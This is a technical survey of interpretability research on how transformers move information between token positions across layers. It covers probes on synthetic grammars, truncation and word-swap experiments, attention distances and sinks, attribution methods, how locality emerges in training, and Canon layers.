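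In layer 1, position 2 encodes the symbol that generated tokens 1 and 2. In layer 2, position 4 encodes the symbol that generated tokens 1 to 4, and in layer 3, position 8 encodes the one that generated tokens 1 to 8. The earliest token in each group is one, three and seven positions back, which is exactly as far as a relay would reach if each layer doubled the number of tokens covered. The pattern repeats along the sequence but is less clean from layer 3 on. Layer 3 already encodes part of the symbol that generated 16 tokens, a layer earlier than expected.

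Position 3 shows a more specific sign of relaying, because it encodes the symbol above tokens 1 and 2 in layer 2, one layer after position 2 does. It could have read both tokens directly and computed the symbol in layer 1, so the delay suggests that it reads the finished symbol from position 2. However, near the end of the sequence, position 31 already holds a small trace of the preceding pair's symbol in layer 1 (3.7% of its variance). Cagnetta and Acevedo did not intervene on the activations to test the route, and the map comes from one language and one training run. The language's binary structure also makes doubling a natural solution.

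The first part of *Physics of Language Models*, by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023), uses harder languages with seven levels, where each symbol expands into two or three symbols on the next level. Sequences are typically 200 to 300 tokens long. The main languages have only three different tokens, and three symbols on each level between the top one and the tokens. A few neighbouring tokens therefore reveal little about the phrase they belong to.

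Allen-Zhu and Li trained 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2 and used a probe that can combine several positions:

$$G_i(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{16}\sum_k w_{r,i\to k}\,f_r(x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the vector at position $k$ and each $f_r$ is a linear classifier. The weights $w_{r,i\to k}$ depend on the positions $i$ and $k$ but not on the text, so the probe can't search for a particular token. For every token, the probe predicts the type of the phrase containing that token at each level. This may require later tokens, because the start of a phrase often doesn't determine its type.

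The table gives the full probe's accuracy on the last layer for the hardest language. DeBERTa is a variant of BERT trained to fill in missing tokens.

| Tokens in the phrase | GPT-2 with learned positions | GPT-2 with rotary encoding | DeBERTa | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| 4–9 | 97.6% | 97.7% | 99.6% | 49.9% |
| 8–27 | 94.3% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
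| 16–81 | 88.4% | 93.3% | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| 32–243 | 85.9% | 94.2% | 77.5% | 68.6% |

The probe's accuracy on the untrained network is well above one in three, so part of its success comes from the tokens and the probe itself. Training still improves accuracy a lot at every level, although the gain for the longest phrases is much smaller with learned position embeddings than with rotary encoding.

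Allen-Zhu and Li masked the probe to find out where the information is. One version could read only position $i$, and another could also read the positions on either side. At the last token of a phrase, these restricted probes still accurately predicted the phrase's type, so the model stores a summary of the phrase at or next to its end. DeBERTa did not store such a summary for long phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li also probed every layer and could decode the types of longer phrases only in deeper layers, as one would expect if the model builds longer phrases from shorter ones.

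They also probed for where phrases end, which the model must detect before it can use such summaries. The full probe was at least 98% accurate at every level in the hardest language. That figure overstates how well the model detects phrase ends, because most tokens don't end a long phrase. For the longest phrases, the untrained network reached 99.4%, compared with 99.7% for the trained model with learned positions.

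Attention patterns suggest how the model uses the summaries. After subtracting the average attention for each distance, Allen-Zhu and Li found that the last token of a phrase attends especially to the ends of the nearest earlier phrases. A standard parsing algorithm needs the same links, because it recognises a two-part phrase by combining a stored result for the first part, available where that part ends, with the result for the second. The nearest phrase end can be hundreds of tokens away, so a relay between neighbouring phrases may still span a long stretch of text.

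The masked probes and the attention patterns fit a relay well, but the group did not replace a summary to see whether later positions depend on it. The summaries may also be breadcrumbs, since the phrase's type helps predict what follows the phrase.

In one control model, each head gave equal weight to a fixed number of preceding tokens, in windows of 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255. The model learned the harder languages better than the ordinary GPT-2 with learned positions, and the full probe scored at least 93.2% on every level of the hardest one. The averages evidently preserved enough information for this task, which is some evidence against the claim that averaging destroys distant signals. The result is weaker evidence about long chains of hops, because the largest window covers most of a typical sequence.

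### A direct read in nested brackets

Nested structure does not always lead to a relay. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that must match each closing bracket to its opening bracket. The attention maps show broad attention in the first layer. In the second layer, each closing bracket attends almost entirely to its matching opening bracket, whatever lies between them, so the final step is a direct read. The first layer may help by collecting information about nesting depth, which a later head could use to find the matching bracket.

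A difference between brackets and phrases is plausible because an opening bracket carries all the information the model needs, so a later head can fetch it once it locates the bracket. The model must compute a phrase's type before any token holds it, and storing the result means later positions don't have to compute it again.

### Peaks in the middle layers

Most curves for natural text come from a few token positions, and many have the same shape. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) probes for the type of a relative clause in Greek sentences. Before the clause, accuracy is at chance in every layer, as the causal mask requires. After it, accuracy is already above chance in the early layers, peaks in the middle layers and falls towards chance in the last ones. This curve could arise whether later tokens get the information through their neighbours or directly from the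 clause.

The largest comparison suggests that the shape of a probe curve reveals little about the route information takes. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) probed 21 models: six transformers, six hybrids and nine recurrent models with no attention, most of them state-space models such as Mamba. In one task, the models had to find the value of one key in a list of 35 key-value pairs, and in the other, they had to answer a question from 13 documents, one of which contained the answer.

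At each layer, a linear probe used the final token's vector to predict where the answer was, out of 11 possible locations for the pairs and 7 for the documents. Chance accuracy was therefore 9.1% for the pairs and 14.3% for the documents. Hoang and colleagues never put related examples in both the training and test sets, repeated each probe with five random seeds, and ran controls with shuffled labels.

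| Models | Pairs, best layer | Pairs, last layer | Documents, best layer | Documents, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 94.2% | 78.3% | 68.2% | 40.9% |
| Recurrent models | 65.0% | 49.5% | 43.1% | 28.9% |
| Hybrids | 99.0% | 92.9% | 60.1% | 40.4% |

(The averages leave out Qwen 2.5 32B, which is much larger than the other models.)

In all 42 combinations of model and task, accuracy peaked before the last layer, and in 35 of them the peak came between one third and two thirds of the way through the network. Some peaks were barely higher than the final accuracy. On the pairs, Llama 3.1 8B reached 100% at layer 10 of 32 and still scored 99.8% at the end, so the exact peak layer means little there. Where accuracy drops a lot after the peak, the model may no longer need the location.

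The most useful comparison is with recurrent models, which have no attention heads that could read the answer directly. Their probe curves still peak before the last layer, usually near the middle, so a peak in the middle layers can't be evidence for either direct reading or relaying.

The effect of the answer's location on accuracy is more informative. When the requested pair was in the middle of the list, average accuracy was 88.2% for transformers and 98.2% for hybrids, but only 40.7% for recurrent models. For pairs at the end of the list, all three groups scored above 90%. Transformers therefore lose little accuracy at longer distances on this task. This fits a direct read, which the needle-retrieval probe in hybrids also pointed to as the last step, but a relay with a few long hops is still possible. On the documents, transformers too fell to 51.7% in the middle. To find the right document,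 the model has to understand the question and compare it with several passages, so the drop could come from any of those steps and not only from the distance the information has to travel.

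## Whether early layers favour nearby text when no probe is trained

A trained probe can make a signal look local when it isn't. If early layers also favour nearby text in measurements without a probe, the probe can't be the only reason the signal looks local. Researchers have made such measurements by cutting off the start of a text, swapping single words, recording which tokens attention heads attend to, and deleting layers.

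### Cutting off the start of the text

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried the first of these for *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts on how language models recall facts. They had noticed that early layers mostly combine the tokens of a name, and that adding earlier context, as in "Mr Michael Jordan", hardly changed the result. They hypothesised that the first 10 to 20% of layers might specialise in nearby text at every token, and that only later layers bring in text from more than about ten tokens back.

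To test this, they took arbitrary texts from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and saved the residual stream at one token after every layer. They then cut the text down to the last $k$ tokens, ran the model again and compared the two vectors. Residual streams share a large common component that makes any two of them look alike, so the group first subtracted the mean vector over all tokens, $\mu^l$:

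$$s_k^l=\cos\bigl(x^l_{\text{full}}-\mu^l,\;x^l_{\text{last }k}-\mu^l\bigr)$$

A value of 1 means that the earlier text made no difference to the vector's direction at layer $l$.

With five tokens kept, similarity was much higher in the early layers than in later ones. It fell gradually between layers 0 and 10, roughly levelled off, and rose again in the final layer. The group calls this a soft specialisation because similarity was below 1 even in the early layers. Even with ten tokens kept, similarity was usually not close to 1.

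Nearby tokens make a large difference from the first layer on. When the group kept only the current token and the marker that opens the text, similarity was much lower than with five tokens, even right after layer 0. They ran this check because each layer changes the residual stream only a little, so early similarity might have been high simply because early vectors consist mostly of the current token's embedding, which truncation leaves unchanged.

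Similarity varied widely around the median, depending on the kind of token. After layer 0, with ten tokens kept, it was extremely high for tokens made of letters, which include most word fragments. It was notably lower for 23 common words such as "the" and "which", and also low for commas, full stops and newlines. The group guesses that the model has to combine a fragment with its neighbours before it can do much else with it (detokenization), whereas a common word already has a clear meaning, so long-range processing can start sooner. The representation at a comma may also summarise a clause longer than ten tokens, which would fit the finding that Pythia 2.8B stores sentiment at commas.

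Truncation may cause some of the low similarity at punctuation. Models sometimes use an early full stop or newline as a "resting position" with a very large vector, and cutting the text can turn an ordinary full stop into one. Truncation also redistributes attention. A head that spread its weight evenly over 500 tokens must put all of it on the few that remain, which changes the vector even if nothing in the distant text mattered. The test may therefore overstate how much distant text contributes in the early layers.

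The similarity values are also hard to convert into amounts of information. The group suggests squaring them, so that 0.9 means about 81% of the information is shared. That works if truncation only removes information. If truncation instead replaces the lost part with something unrelated of the same size, a similarity of 0.9 means 90% is shared.

### The dispute over the curves

A reader objected in the comments that the curves for five and ten tokens fall almost in parallel. If the model took in nearer text first, the ten-token curve should start to fall at a deeper layer, but both curves fall mostly over layers 0 to 10. The reader inferred that the model takes in context from both ranges in the same layers, and that nearer context simply matters more.

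One author replied that five and ten tokens back are both short range, usually within the same sentence. The claim was that early layers use text from 100 tokens back less often, and parallel curves are consistent with that. The reader then asked why the plot didn't include longer truncations, and pointed out that the ten-token curve also falls mainly in the early layers.

The ten-token run lacks only text more than ten tokens back, so its curve suggests that such text starts to have an effect almost immediately, rather than after a local stage has finished. The plot supports a weaker claim, that the nearest few tokens account for much of what attention adds in the first layers. Curves for 50, 100 and 500 tokens would test the stronger claim that the model uses text from further back as depth increases. If it does, each curve should start to fall at a later layer than the one before.

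Even those curves would need careful interpretation, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The feedforward blocks in layers 4 to 10 can amplify a difference that enters at layer 3, even if no more information arrives from distant text.

### Swapping one word

Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, took 600-word passages, replaced one word at a time with another that fitted the context, and measured how much each unit in a layer changed at that word and at later ones. They defined a unit's integration window $\theta(\Delta)$ as its average change at distance $\Delta$ from the swapped word, divided by its change at the swapped word. The method uses neither a probe nor attention weights.

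In the smallest GPT-2, the windows grew longer with depth. The best fit combined a power law, which falls slowly, with an exponential, which falls fast:

$$\theta(\Delta)\approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a}+(1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

At layer 2, the median $b$ was 4.386, so the exponential part dropped to about 1% of its starting value one word away. At layer 6, $b$ was 0.697, and the exponential part halved with each word. The power-law exponent $a$ fell from 1.022 at layer 3 to 0.512 at layer 12. Based on the power-law part alone, a word 100 positions back had about 10% of the effect of a word 10 positions back at layer 3, and about 31% at layer 12. An untrained GPT-2 had flat windows in every layer, apart from a peak at the swapped word, so the method doesn't create the locality.

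Windows can lengthen with depth even if deeper heads don't read further. If every layer read the original words directly and with the same reach, distant words would still gain influence relative to the current word, because each layer adds more about them while the current word's embedding enters only once. But the ratio between the effects of words 10 and 100 positions back would stay the same. In GPT-2 that ratio changed, so either deeper heads reach further or the information makes several hops. In LLaMA, the decay rates changed comparatively little, and most of the lengthening came from the growing share $c$ of the power-law part, which this accumulation could partly explain.

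Deep layers can reach far back but still depend mostly on nearby text. Sentence boundaries, as well as distance, limit the windows. In sequences of five 12-word sentences without punctuation, a word's influence in the deeper layers dropped at the sentence boundary by more than distance alone would predict. The median boundary effect in GPT-2 rose from 0.003 at layer 1 to 0.074 at layer 12. Liu and Ding (2025) compared models' predictions from a short window with predictions from the full text, and also found that the predictions relied mainly on words in the same sentence or clause.

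### How far heads attend at each depth

The reader who questioned the truncation test suggested looking at attention distances instead. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, had measured these for the smallest GPT-2 on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They averaged the distance between tokens, weighted by attention:

$$\bar D=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}a_{i,j}\,(i-j)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}a_{i,j}}$$

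with both sums also running over all sentences. The distance was greatest in the deepest layers, although heads in the same layer differed widely. The sentences had about 28 tokens on average, so even the longest reads were short by the standards of a document.

Vig and Belinkov left out attention to the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of all attention on average and more than 97% in some heads. The first token acts as an attention sink, and heads seem to attend to it by default when no other token is relevant. Including it would largely determine the measured distance. At the 28th token, a weight of 57% on the first token adds about 15 tokens to the mean distance. If the other 43% goes to tokens four positions back on average, it adds less than two.

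Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, measured the share of attention going to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens in text from the Pile. Heads in early layers strongly favoured nearby tokens, and attention became less local with depth. They also tracked total attention to the previous five tokens in three model families, as one of several signs that models work in stages.

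Sinks affect this measure too. Suppose a head gives the last five tokens 80% of the attention that doesn't go to a sink. Their share of all attention is 80% if there is no sink but 34% if a sink receives 57%, even though the head divides the remaining attention in the same way. The first layers of GPT-2 give little attention to the first token, so the growth of sinks in later layers could explain part of the decline with depth. It can't explain all of it, because Vig and Belinkov's distances increase with depth even when the first token is excluded.

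Tokens near the start of a text are another source of bias, because they can attend only to nearby tokens. *Prism Transformer* (2026) avoids this by averaging over the second half of 1,024-token windows, where every token has at least 512 tokens of context. It compares a standard transformer with one that has wider heads in its early layers. Early-layer attention was more local in the modified model, but attention patterns in the final layers were the same in both. How far back early layers attend therefore depends partly on how developers divide a layer into heads.

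Averages per layer also hide differences between heads. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in most layers of models with full attention, most heads attend far back and only a small subset focuses on local patterns. Dangal and Shakya found that average attention weight falls steeply over the first 40 or 50 tokens back, approximately, and then levels off, which is compatible with some heads attending far back.

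*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) measures which tokens receive similar information, but not where heads read it. It compares the attention outputs of all pairs of tokens in a 128-token text. Similar pairs were spread over all distances in layer 1, but were almost all close together in layer 6. This seems to be evidence against early layers favouring nearby text, but two neighbouring tokens would also have similar outputs if both read the same distant sentence.

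### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues also skipped single layers or swapped two adjacent layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without any retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Skipping or swapping the first layer, however, was catastrophic in every model. The group interprets the first few layers as a stage in which the model combines nearby tokens into words and names.

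That stage is plausible, but the damage from deleting the first layer is weak evidence for it. Deletion removes the feedforward block as well as attention, and later layers then receive vectors unlike any they received in training. Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. If so, the damage can't come from losing nearby text. But the truncation test contradicts this description, because the five nearest tokens already made a large difference after layer 0. Blocking only the first layer's attention to nearby tokens would be a better test of whether losing local context contributes to the damage.

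Swapping two adjacent layers breaks any relay whose two hops lie in exactly those layers. In the middle of the network, a swap did even less harm than deleting one layer. So either most next-token predictions on ordinary text don't depend on a relay between two particular adjacent layers, or the models have another route. A swap wouldn't break relays whose hops lie several layers apart.

### Why attention weight is a poor measure of information flow

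Attention weights don't include the size of the value vectors they multiply. Suppose a sink gets 60% of the attention and its value vector has length 0.1, so it contributes 0.06. A word that gets 10% of the attention and has a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, more than three times as much. An attention map would still show the sink as six times as important as the word.

A second problem is that vectors in deeper layers already mix information from many tokens. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured how much this matters in BERT, using 1,800 texts of up to 64 tokens. They calculated how strongly a head's output $o_j$ at position $j$ responds to small changes in a vector $x_i$:

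$$C(x_i,o_j)=\frac{\lVert\partial o_j/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert\partial o_j/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

When $x_i$ was the vector the head reads, the correlation between this attribution and the attention weights was above 0.85 for 90% of heads. When $x_i$ was the original input embedding, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. An attention map therefore shows fairly well which positions a head reads, but not which words the information came from.

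The same study shows that an apparent attention sink can hold information from the text. Many heads in BERT put most of their attention on the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the ends of its segments. Input attribution showed that the segment markers held general context from the text, so heads that attended to them in the middle layers were collecting information from many words. An analysis that ignores all attention to such tokens could therefore miss a relay. The first token in GPT-2 doesn't pose this risk, because the causal mask keeps all later text out of its vector.

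*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) describes a small transformer that may work like BERT in this respect. Given expressions such as "id + id * id", it showed no preference for nearby tokens, and almost all attention in both layers went to a few positions near the start. The paper interprets this as every token sending information to these positions and retrieving an answer from them, though attention maps alone can't confirm it. Such a relay would not depend on tokens being close together, and it would require attention in both directions.

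### Recent attribution studies

Newer methods assign influence without relying on attention weights. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) uses integrated gradients, which move the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to its actual value and add up the output's response at each step. It applies them to one BERT layer at a time, so the result includes the size of the value vectors and the effect of the feedforward block.

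Suzuki and colleagues show the pattern for one sentence about a company's results. In layer 0, each token drew mainly on itself and its neighbours. Around layer 4, the words "The firm's drop in net" drew increasingly on "a decline of 19%", much later in the sentence. In layers 9 to 11, contributions were spread almost evenly. This matches the trend in attention distance, but they present it only as an illustration and didn't measure the trend across sentences.

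Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, report what looks like the opposite trend, with importance becoming more local in deeper layers. They gave four models, including Llama 3 8B, ten-word stretches of text and measured how much of the next-token prediction passes through each position's vector at each layer. In the early layers, the last two words held about 30 to 40% of the importance, compared with 20% if it were spread evenly. By the final layer, nearly all of it was at the last word.

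The two trends are compatible because they concern different questions. The model predicts from the last position, so importance has to end up there. In the early layers, much of the useful information is still at the words it came from, and attention then gathers it at the last position. Rahimi and colleagues' curves show when this happens, but like most probe curves, they are consistent with both a relay through neighbouring tokens and a direct read from the original words.

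### From locality to relaying

The word swaps are the best evidence that early layers favour nearby text even when no probe is trained. They cover long distances, don't use attention weights and give flat windows in an untrained model. Truncation and attention distance also indicate that nearby text has an outsized effect in the early layers. The evidence for a separate local stage, during which distant text is excluded, is much weaker.

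None of this shows that neighbouring tokens pass information on. Truncating a text or swapping a word changes the source, which affects both what later tokens read from it directly and anything relayed between them. Even within a word, a strong preference for nearby tokens doesn't imply a relay. Lad and colleagues found an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that helps to assemble four-token words. At the word's last token, the head attends most strongly to the first token, three positions back, so it reads that token directly even though it is a local head.

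Attention to nearby text is evidence for relaying when information travels further than any single head attends. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) compares these two distances in Qwen3-8B on programs whose lines form a chain. The table shows how many lines back the model attended in each layer, using a threshold of 0.1 on differences in attention, and how many lines the relay advanced.

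| Layer | Furthest attention (lines back) | Advance of the relay (lines) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 17 | 2 | 1 |
| 18 | 2 | 0 |
| 19 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 21 | 6 | 4 |
| 22 | 7 | 3 |

The relay advanced 13 lines in seven layers, although no layer attended more than seven lines back. No single read could cover that distance, so the information must have stopped at least once on the way. In each layer, the relay also advanced no farther than that layer attended, as one would expect if each layer added one hop.

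Attention reached further in later layers, but by one or two lines at a time rather than doubling as in the permutation task. On programs that interleave two chains, heads in layers 20 to 24 gave 62 to 89% of their attention to the relevant chain. In the frozen model, without the small trained add-on (the LoRA in the paper's title), the same heads gave it only 3 to 21%. The extra training may therefore have produced much of this relay. A head could also read a distant line with an attention weight below the threshold, and ruling that out would require intervening on the lines in between.

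## Whether locality is learned, built into the architecture or inherited from language

Early layers of trained models favour nearby text, even in measurements that don't use a trained probe. People who call this preference intrinsic may mean that it exists before training because of how a transformer combines vectors, that the architecture favours it so training tends to produce it on almost any data, or that models learn it because nearby words are usually the most informative ones in human language. The source matters for the dispute about relays because a local pattern that already exists in an untrained network can't be evidence of a learned mechanism.

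### Similar neighbours in an untrained network

One local pattern exists before training. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found that nearby positions have more similar vectors than distant ones in small transformers with a causal mask and no positional encoding. The pattern appears after the first attention layer, even when the weights are random.

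It comes from overlapping averages. An untrained head spreads its weight almost evenly, so its output at position 10 is roughly the average of tokens 1 to 10, and its output at position 9 is the average of the same tokens without the last. If all token vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other, the averages at positions $i<j$ have a dot product of $1/j$ and lengths of $1/\sqrt{i}$ and $1/\sqrt{j}$, so

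$$\cos(\bar x_i,\bar x_j)=\sqrt{i/j}$$

Position 10 therefore has a similarity of 0.95 with position 9, 0.71 with position 5 and 0.32 with position 1. The similarity depends on the ratio of the positions, so positions 100 and 200 are as similar as positions 10 and 20. In the residual stream, each position also keeps its own embedding, which makes the effect much weaker. If attention adds the plain average to the embedding, position 10's similarities with positions 9 and 1 fall to 0.15 and 0.09, but position 9 is still the more similar of the two.

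Zuo and colleagues measured only this order. With $C_{ki}$ for the similarity between the vectors at positions $k$ and $i$, their score for position $k$ is

$$P_k=\frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}}\sum_{i<j\le k}\mathbb{1}\left[C_{ki}<C_{kj}\right]$$

This measure is the share of pairs in which the position closer to $k$ has the more similar vector. Random similarities give about 0.5, and similarities that always fall with distance give 1. The group trained six-layer models on four digit-string tasks, such as adding two numbers or reversing a sequence, and the table gives averages over all four.

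| | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Training weakened the pattern, most in the later layers, so these models did not learn it from their data. The pattern depends on the causal mask, and a model with attention in both directions did not have it. It also disappeared when the initial weights were ten times larger than usual, presumably because larger weights make attention uneven from the start.

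Neighbouring tokens can have similar vectors even when the model does not attend locally. The heads in this untrained model attend almost evenly to the whole text. This agrees with the word-swap experiments, in which an untrained GPT-2 had flat integration windows. However, overlapping averages can mislead methods that compare vectors, and may partly explain why structural probes find false grammatical links between words that are close in the text. Zuo and colleagues also trained probes to predict a token's position in the untrained models. The similarity between the token's vector and the last vector was a useful input, while the token's vector alone was the worst of the three inputs they tried. The inputs in their four tasks had at most 22 tokens, and the effect may not be as strong in a large model with positional encoding.

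Some positional encodings make attention local from the start. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* tests a form of ALiBi that adds $-|i-j|\cdot 2^{-8h/H}$ to the attention scores of head $h$ out of $H$. With eight heads, this multiplies the weight of a token ten positions back by less than 0.01 in the steepest head and by 0.96 in the flattest. An ALiBi model therefore has both local and long-range heads before training. GPT-2 learns its preference for nearby tokens during training. Models with rotary encoding rebuild split words in fewer layers. This encoding gives every head access to relative distance, but it has little effect before training, when attention scores are close to zero.

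### A first layer that learns to copy its neighbours

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, tracked how a first layer becomes local. They trained a two-layer transformer without feedforward blocks on a harder version of the induction task, in which the model has to find an earlier stretch of three tokens that matches the last three and predict the token that followed it. Each sequence had ten tokens, each randomly +1 or −1. At many points during training, they fitted a linear probe to the first layer's output to recover, at each position, the current token and the three before it. The probe's error fell substantially as training went on.

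The tokens are independent of each other, so the probe could not predict a token's neighbours from the token itself, as probes on ordinary text can. The layer must have learned to copy them. This locality can't come from language, since the sequences aren't language. The task requires the copying, because the model can only match a stretch of three tokens if some position holds all three. But the probe did not test for tokens further back, so the result doesn't show that the layer copied neighbouring tokens in preference to others.

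The group also analysed a simpler model mathematically. Its first layer has a single trainable number $p$, and the attention weight of a token $d$ positions back is proportional to $e^{-p(d-1)}$. In a long text, the preceding token receives $1-e^{-p}$ of the attention, which is 63% for $p=1$ and 99% for $p=5$. Wang and colleagues proved that training makes $p$ grow without limit, so the layer ends up copying only the preceding token. The setup allowed few other outcomes, since $p$ controls only how quickly attention falls with distance and the task rewards copying the preceding token.

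Their analysis of the order of learning applies more widely. The simplified model has to learn two things at once: a local rule, which is to repeat the token two places before the current one, and induction, which requires matching content at any distance. The positional part of an attention score depends directly on $p$. The content part depends on the product of a query weight and a key weight. If both weights start at a tiny value $\sigma$, each one's training signal is proportional to the other, so they grow exponentially from almost nothing while $p$ grows at a steady rate. To grow from 0.01 to 1, a weight must increase by a factor of 100, which takes about 4.6 time constants ($\ln 100$). The model therefore learns the local rule first and then spends a long time on a plateau before it learns induction. The length of the plateau is proportional to

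$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\,L\,\ln(1/\sigma)}{w^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the local rule in the training target relative to induction, $L$ is the length of the text, and $w$ sets how sharply the induction head has to match. Doubling the length of the text doubles the plateau, and raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 quadruples it.

The formula roughly separates the architecture's effect from the data's. The factor $\ln(1/\sigma)$ comes from the way attention computes its scores, and would delay content matching on any data. The factor $(1+\alpha)^2$ comes from the data. The more a model can gain from nearby tokens, the later it learns to use distant ones. Both factors would make a model rely on nearby tokens early in training. The second also fits the finding that retrieval heads form late in hybrids with large windows.

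To test whether the order holds for real text, Wang and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The positional parameters grew first. The query and key weights grew slowly afterwards, and the loss began to fall from a plateau as they did. This is limited evidence that attention was local early on, because the group measured only the overall size of the parameters. Their model also used a distance penalty like ALiBi's, which makes local attention unusually easy to learn. With learned absolute positions, a previous-token head has to match position vectors through the same query and key weights that match content, so it could lose its advantage in learning speed. The group leaves rotary encoding to future work.

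### A transformer without local attention

Training does not always make attention local. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* describes a transformer with 165,953 parameters that was trained to decide whether an arithmetic expression is legal. It attends mainly to a few fixed positions near the start of the input.

The paper sums up the transformer's attention in a locality score, the average distance between the token that attends and the token it attends to, weighted by attention and divided by the length $L$ of the sequence:

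$$S=\frac{1}{L^2}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}a_{i,j}\,|i-j|$$

If every token attends only to itself, the score is 0. If every token attends evenly to the whole sequence, the score is about 1/3, the average distance between two random points on a line of length 1. The transformer's attention matrices scored between 0.28 and 0.38. These values aren't directly comparable with scores for GPT-style models, where tokens can't attend to later tokens and even attention would score about 1/4.

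The score rules out strictly local attention but can't identify the fixed positions. If every token attended to a single position a fraction $p$ of the way through the sequence, the score would be $\tfrac12\bigl(p^2+(1-p)^2\bigr)$. This equals 1/3 when $p$ is about 0.21, so attention to one fixed position can score the same as perfectly even attention. The evidence for fixed positions comes from the attention maps.

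The counterexample is more striking because the task has a local solution. Most of the training expressions had no nested brackets, and an expression without them is legal if it starts and ends with an operand and its operands and operators alternate. Attention from each token to its neighbours would be enough to check this. The transformer instead found a solution with non-local attention. It was trained on expressions of at most 12 tokens but was perfectly accurate on expressions of 1,000. Other transformers, with up to 58,401 parameters, were close to chance by 50 tokens.

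The paper mainly studies a neural cellular automaton with 18,658 parameters, which can work only locally. Its grid has one cell for each pair of tokens, and each cell updates itself from the three-by-three block around it. The result appears in one corner, so information about the rest of the expression has to travel there from cell to cell. The number of steps grows almost in proportion to the length of the expression, as one would expect if information moves only between neighbouring cells. The automaton was 100% accurate on expressions of 1,000 tokens. When the researcher shuffled the cells after every step, accuracy on the test expressions fell from 100% to 54%.

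The automaton can, by design, only relay information locally. The transformer could have done so too but didn't, so local attention in a transformer depends on what it learns, and training doesn't produce it on every task. One small model of one artificial grammar can't show much more than that. Attention to nearby words is probably useful far more consistently in ordinary text.

The word "localization" can be confusing here. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Localization in Small Scale*, use it for attention that collapses onto a few tokens, wherever those tokens are. The grammar transformer's attention is highly localised in this sense. The paper also calls one-hop connections local and multi-hop connections global, so a relay between neighbouring words would count as global.

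### Canon layers

If a transformer needs to move information between neighbouring tokens anyway, a cheap built-in way to do so should help it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu tested this in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* with what he calls Canon layers, after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody with a delay. A Canon layer adds weighted copies of the current vector and the three before it:

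$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{k=0}^{3}w_k\odot h_{t-k}$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, $w_k$ is a learned vector of weights for the token $k$ positions back, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The weights depend on the distance but not on the text. Each transformer layer can include up to four Canon layers, one before the attention block, one on its queries, keys and values, one before the feedforward block, and one inside the feedforward block. In a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, all four together add less than 0.45% to the parameter count.

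Canon layers in effect build a local relay into the architecture. Each one reaches three tokens back, so a 12-layer model with four in every layer can pass information along up to 144 tokens even if no attention head moves information between positions. Canon layers resemble the altered keys that Olsson and colleagues used in place of the previous-token head, but cover three tokens instead of one and apply throughout the network.

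Random weight vectors gave large gains even when they were fixed and never trained. Replacing each vector with a single number, such as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three preceding tokens, could make the model worse. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that a different vector for each distance acts as a label, which lets later layers distinguish which of the three tokens a piece of information came from.

In associative recall, the task that induction heads solve, a model sees A B … A and must predict B. An ordinary transformer normally needs two attention layers for this. A one-layer model can do it by gathering most of the text at the final position and using the feedforward block to extract the answer, but this is inefficient. On sequences of 500 tokens, a one-layer model needed vectors with at least 128 dimensions, while a two-layer model needed only 16. A one-layer model with Canon layers also needed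 only 16, because the Canon layer had already copied A to B's position. Allen-Zhu considers global attention excessive for such a short transfer.

### Gains in reasoning depth

The gains were much larger on a task that chains many lookups. The model reads a list of links between made-up names, each with exactly one successor, and has to find the name $k$ links after a given one. It must answer immediately, without writing out the steps. A transformer with rotary encoding, trained on questions of up to eight links, had almost zero accuracy at four links. With Canon layers, it was more than 50% accurate at eight. In a second version, each name had five to seven tokens, so each link spanned 10 to 14 tokens, far more than the four that one Canon layer covers. The model without Canon layers failed completely on questions of up to 16 links, while the model with them reached high accuracy at 16.

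Part 4.1 reports an overall gain in reasoning depth of two to four times. Gains on other synthetic tasks were smaller. For example, models could follow about 30% more dependencies at once and stored 10 to 15% more facts.

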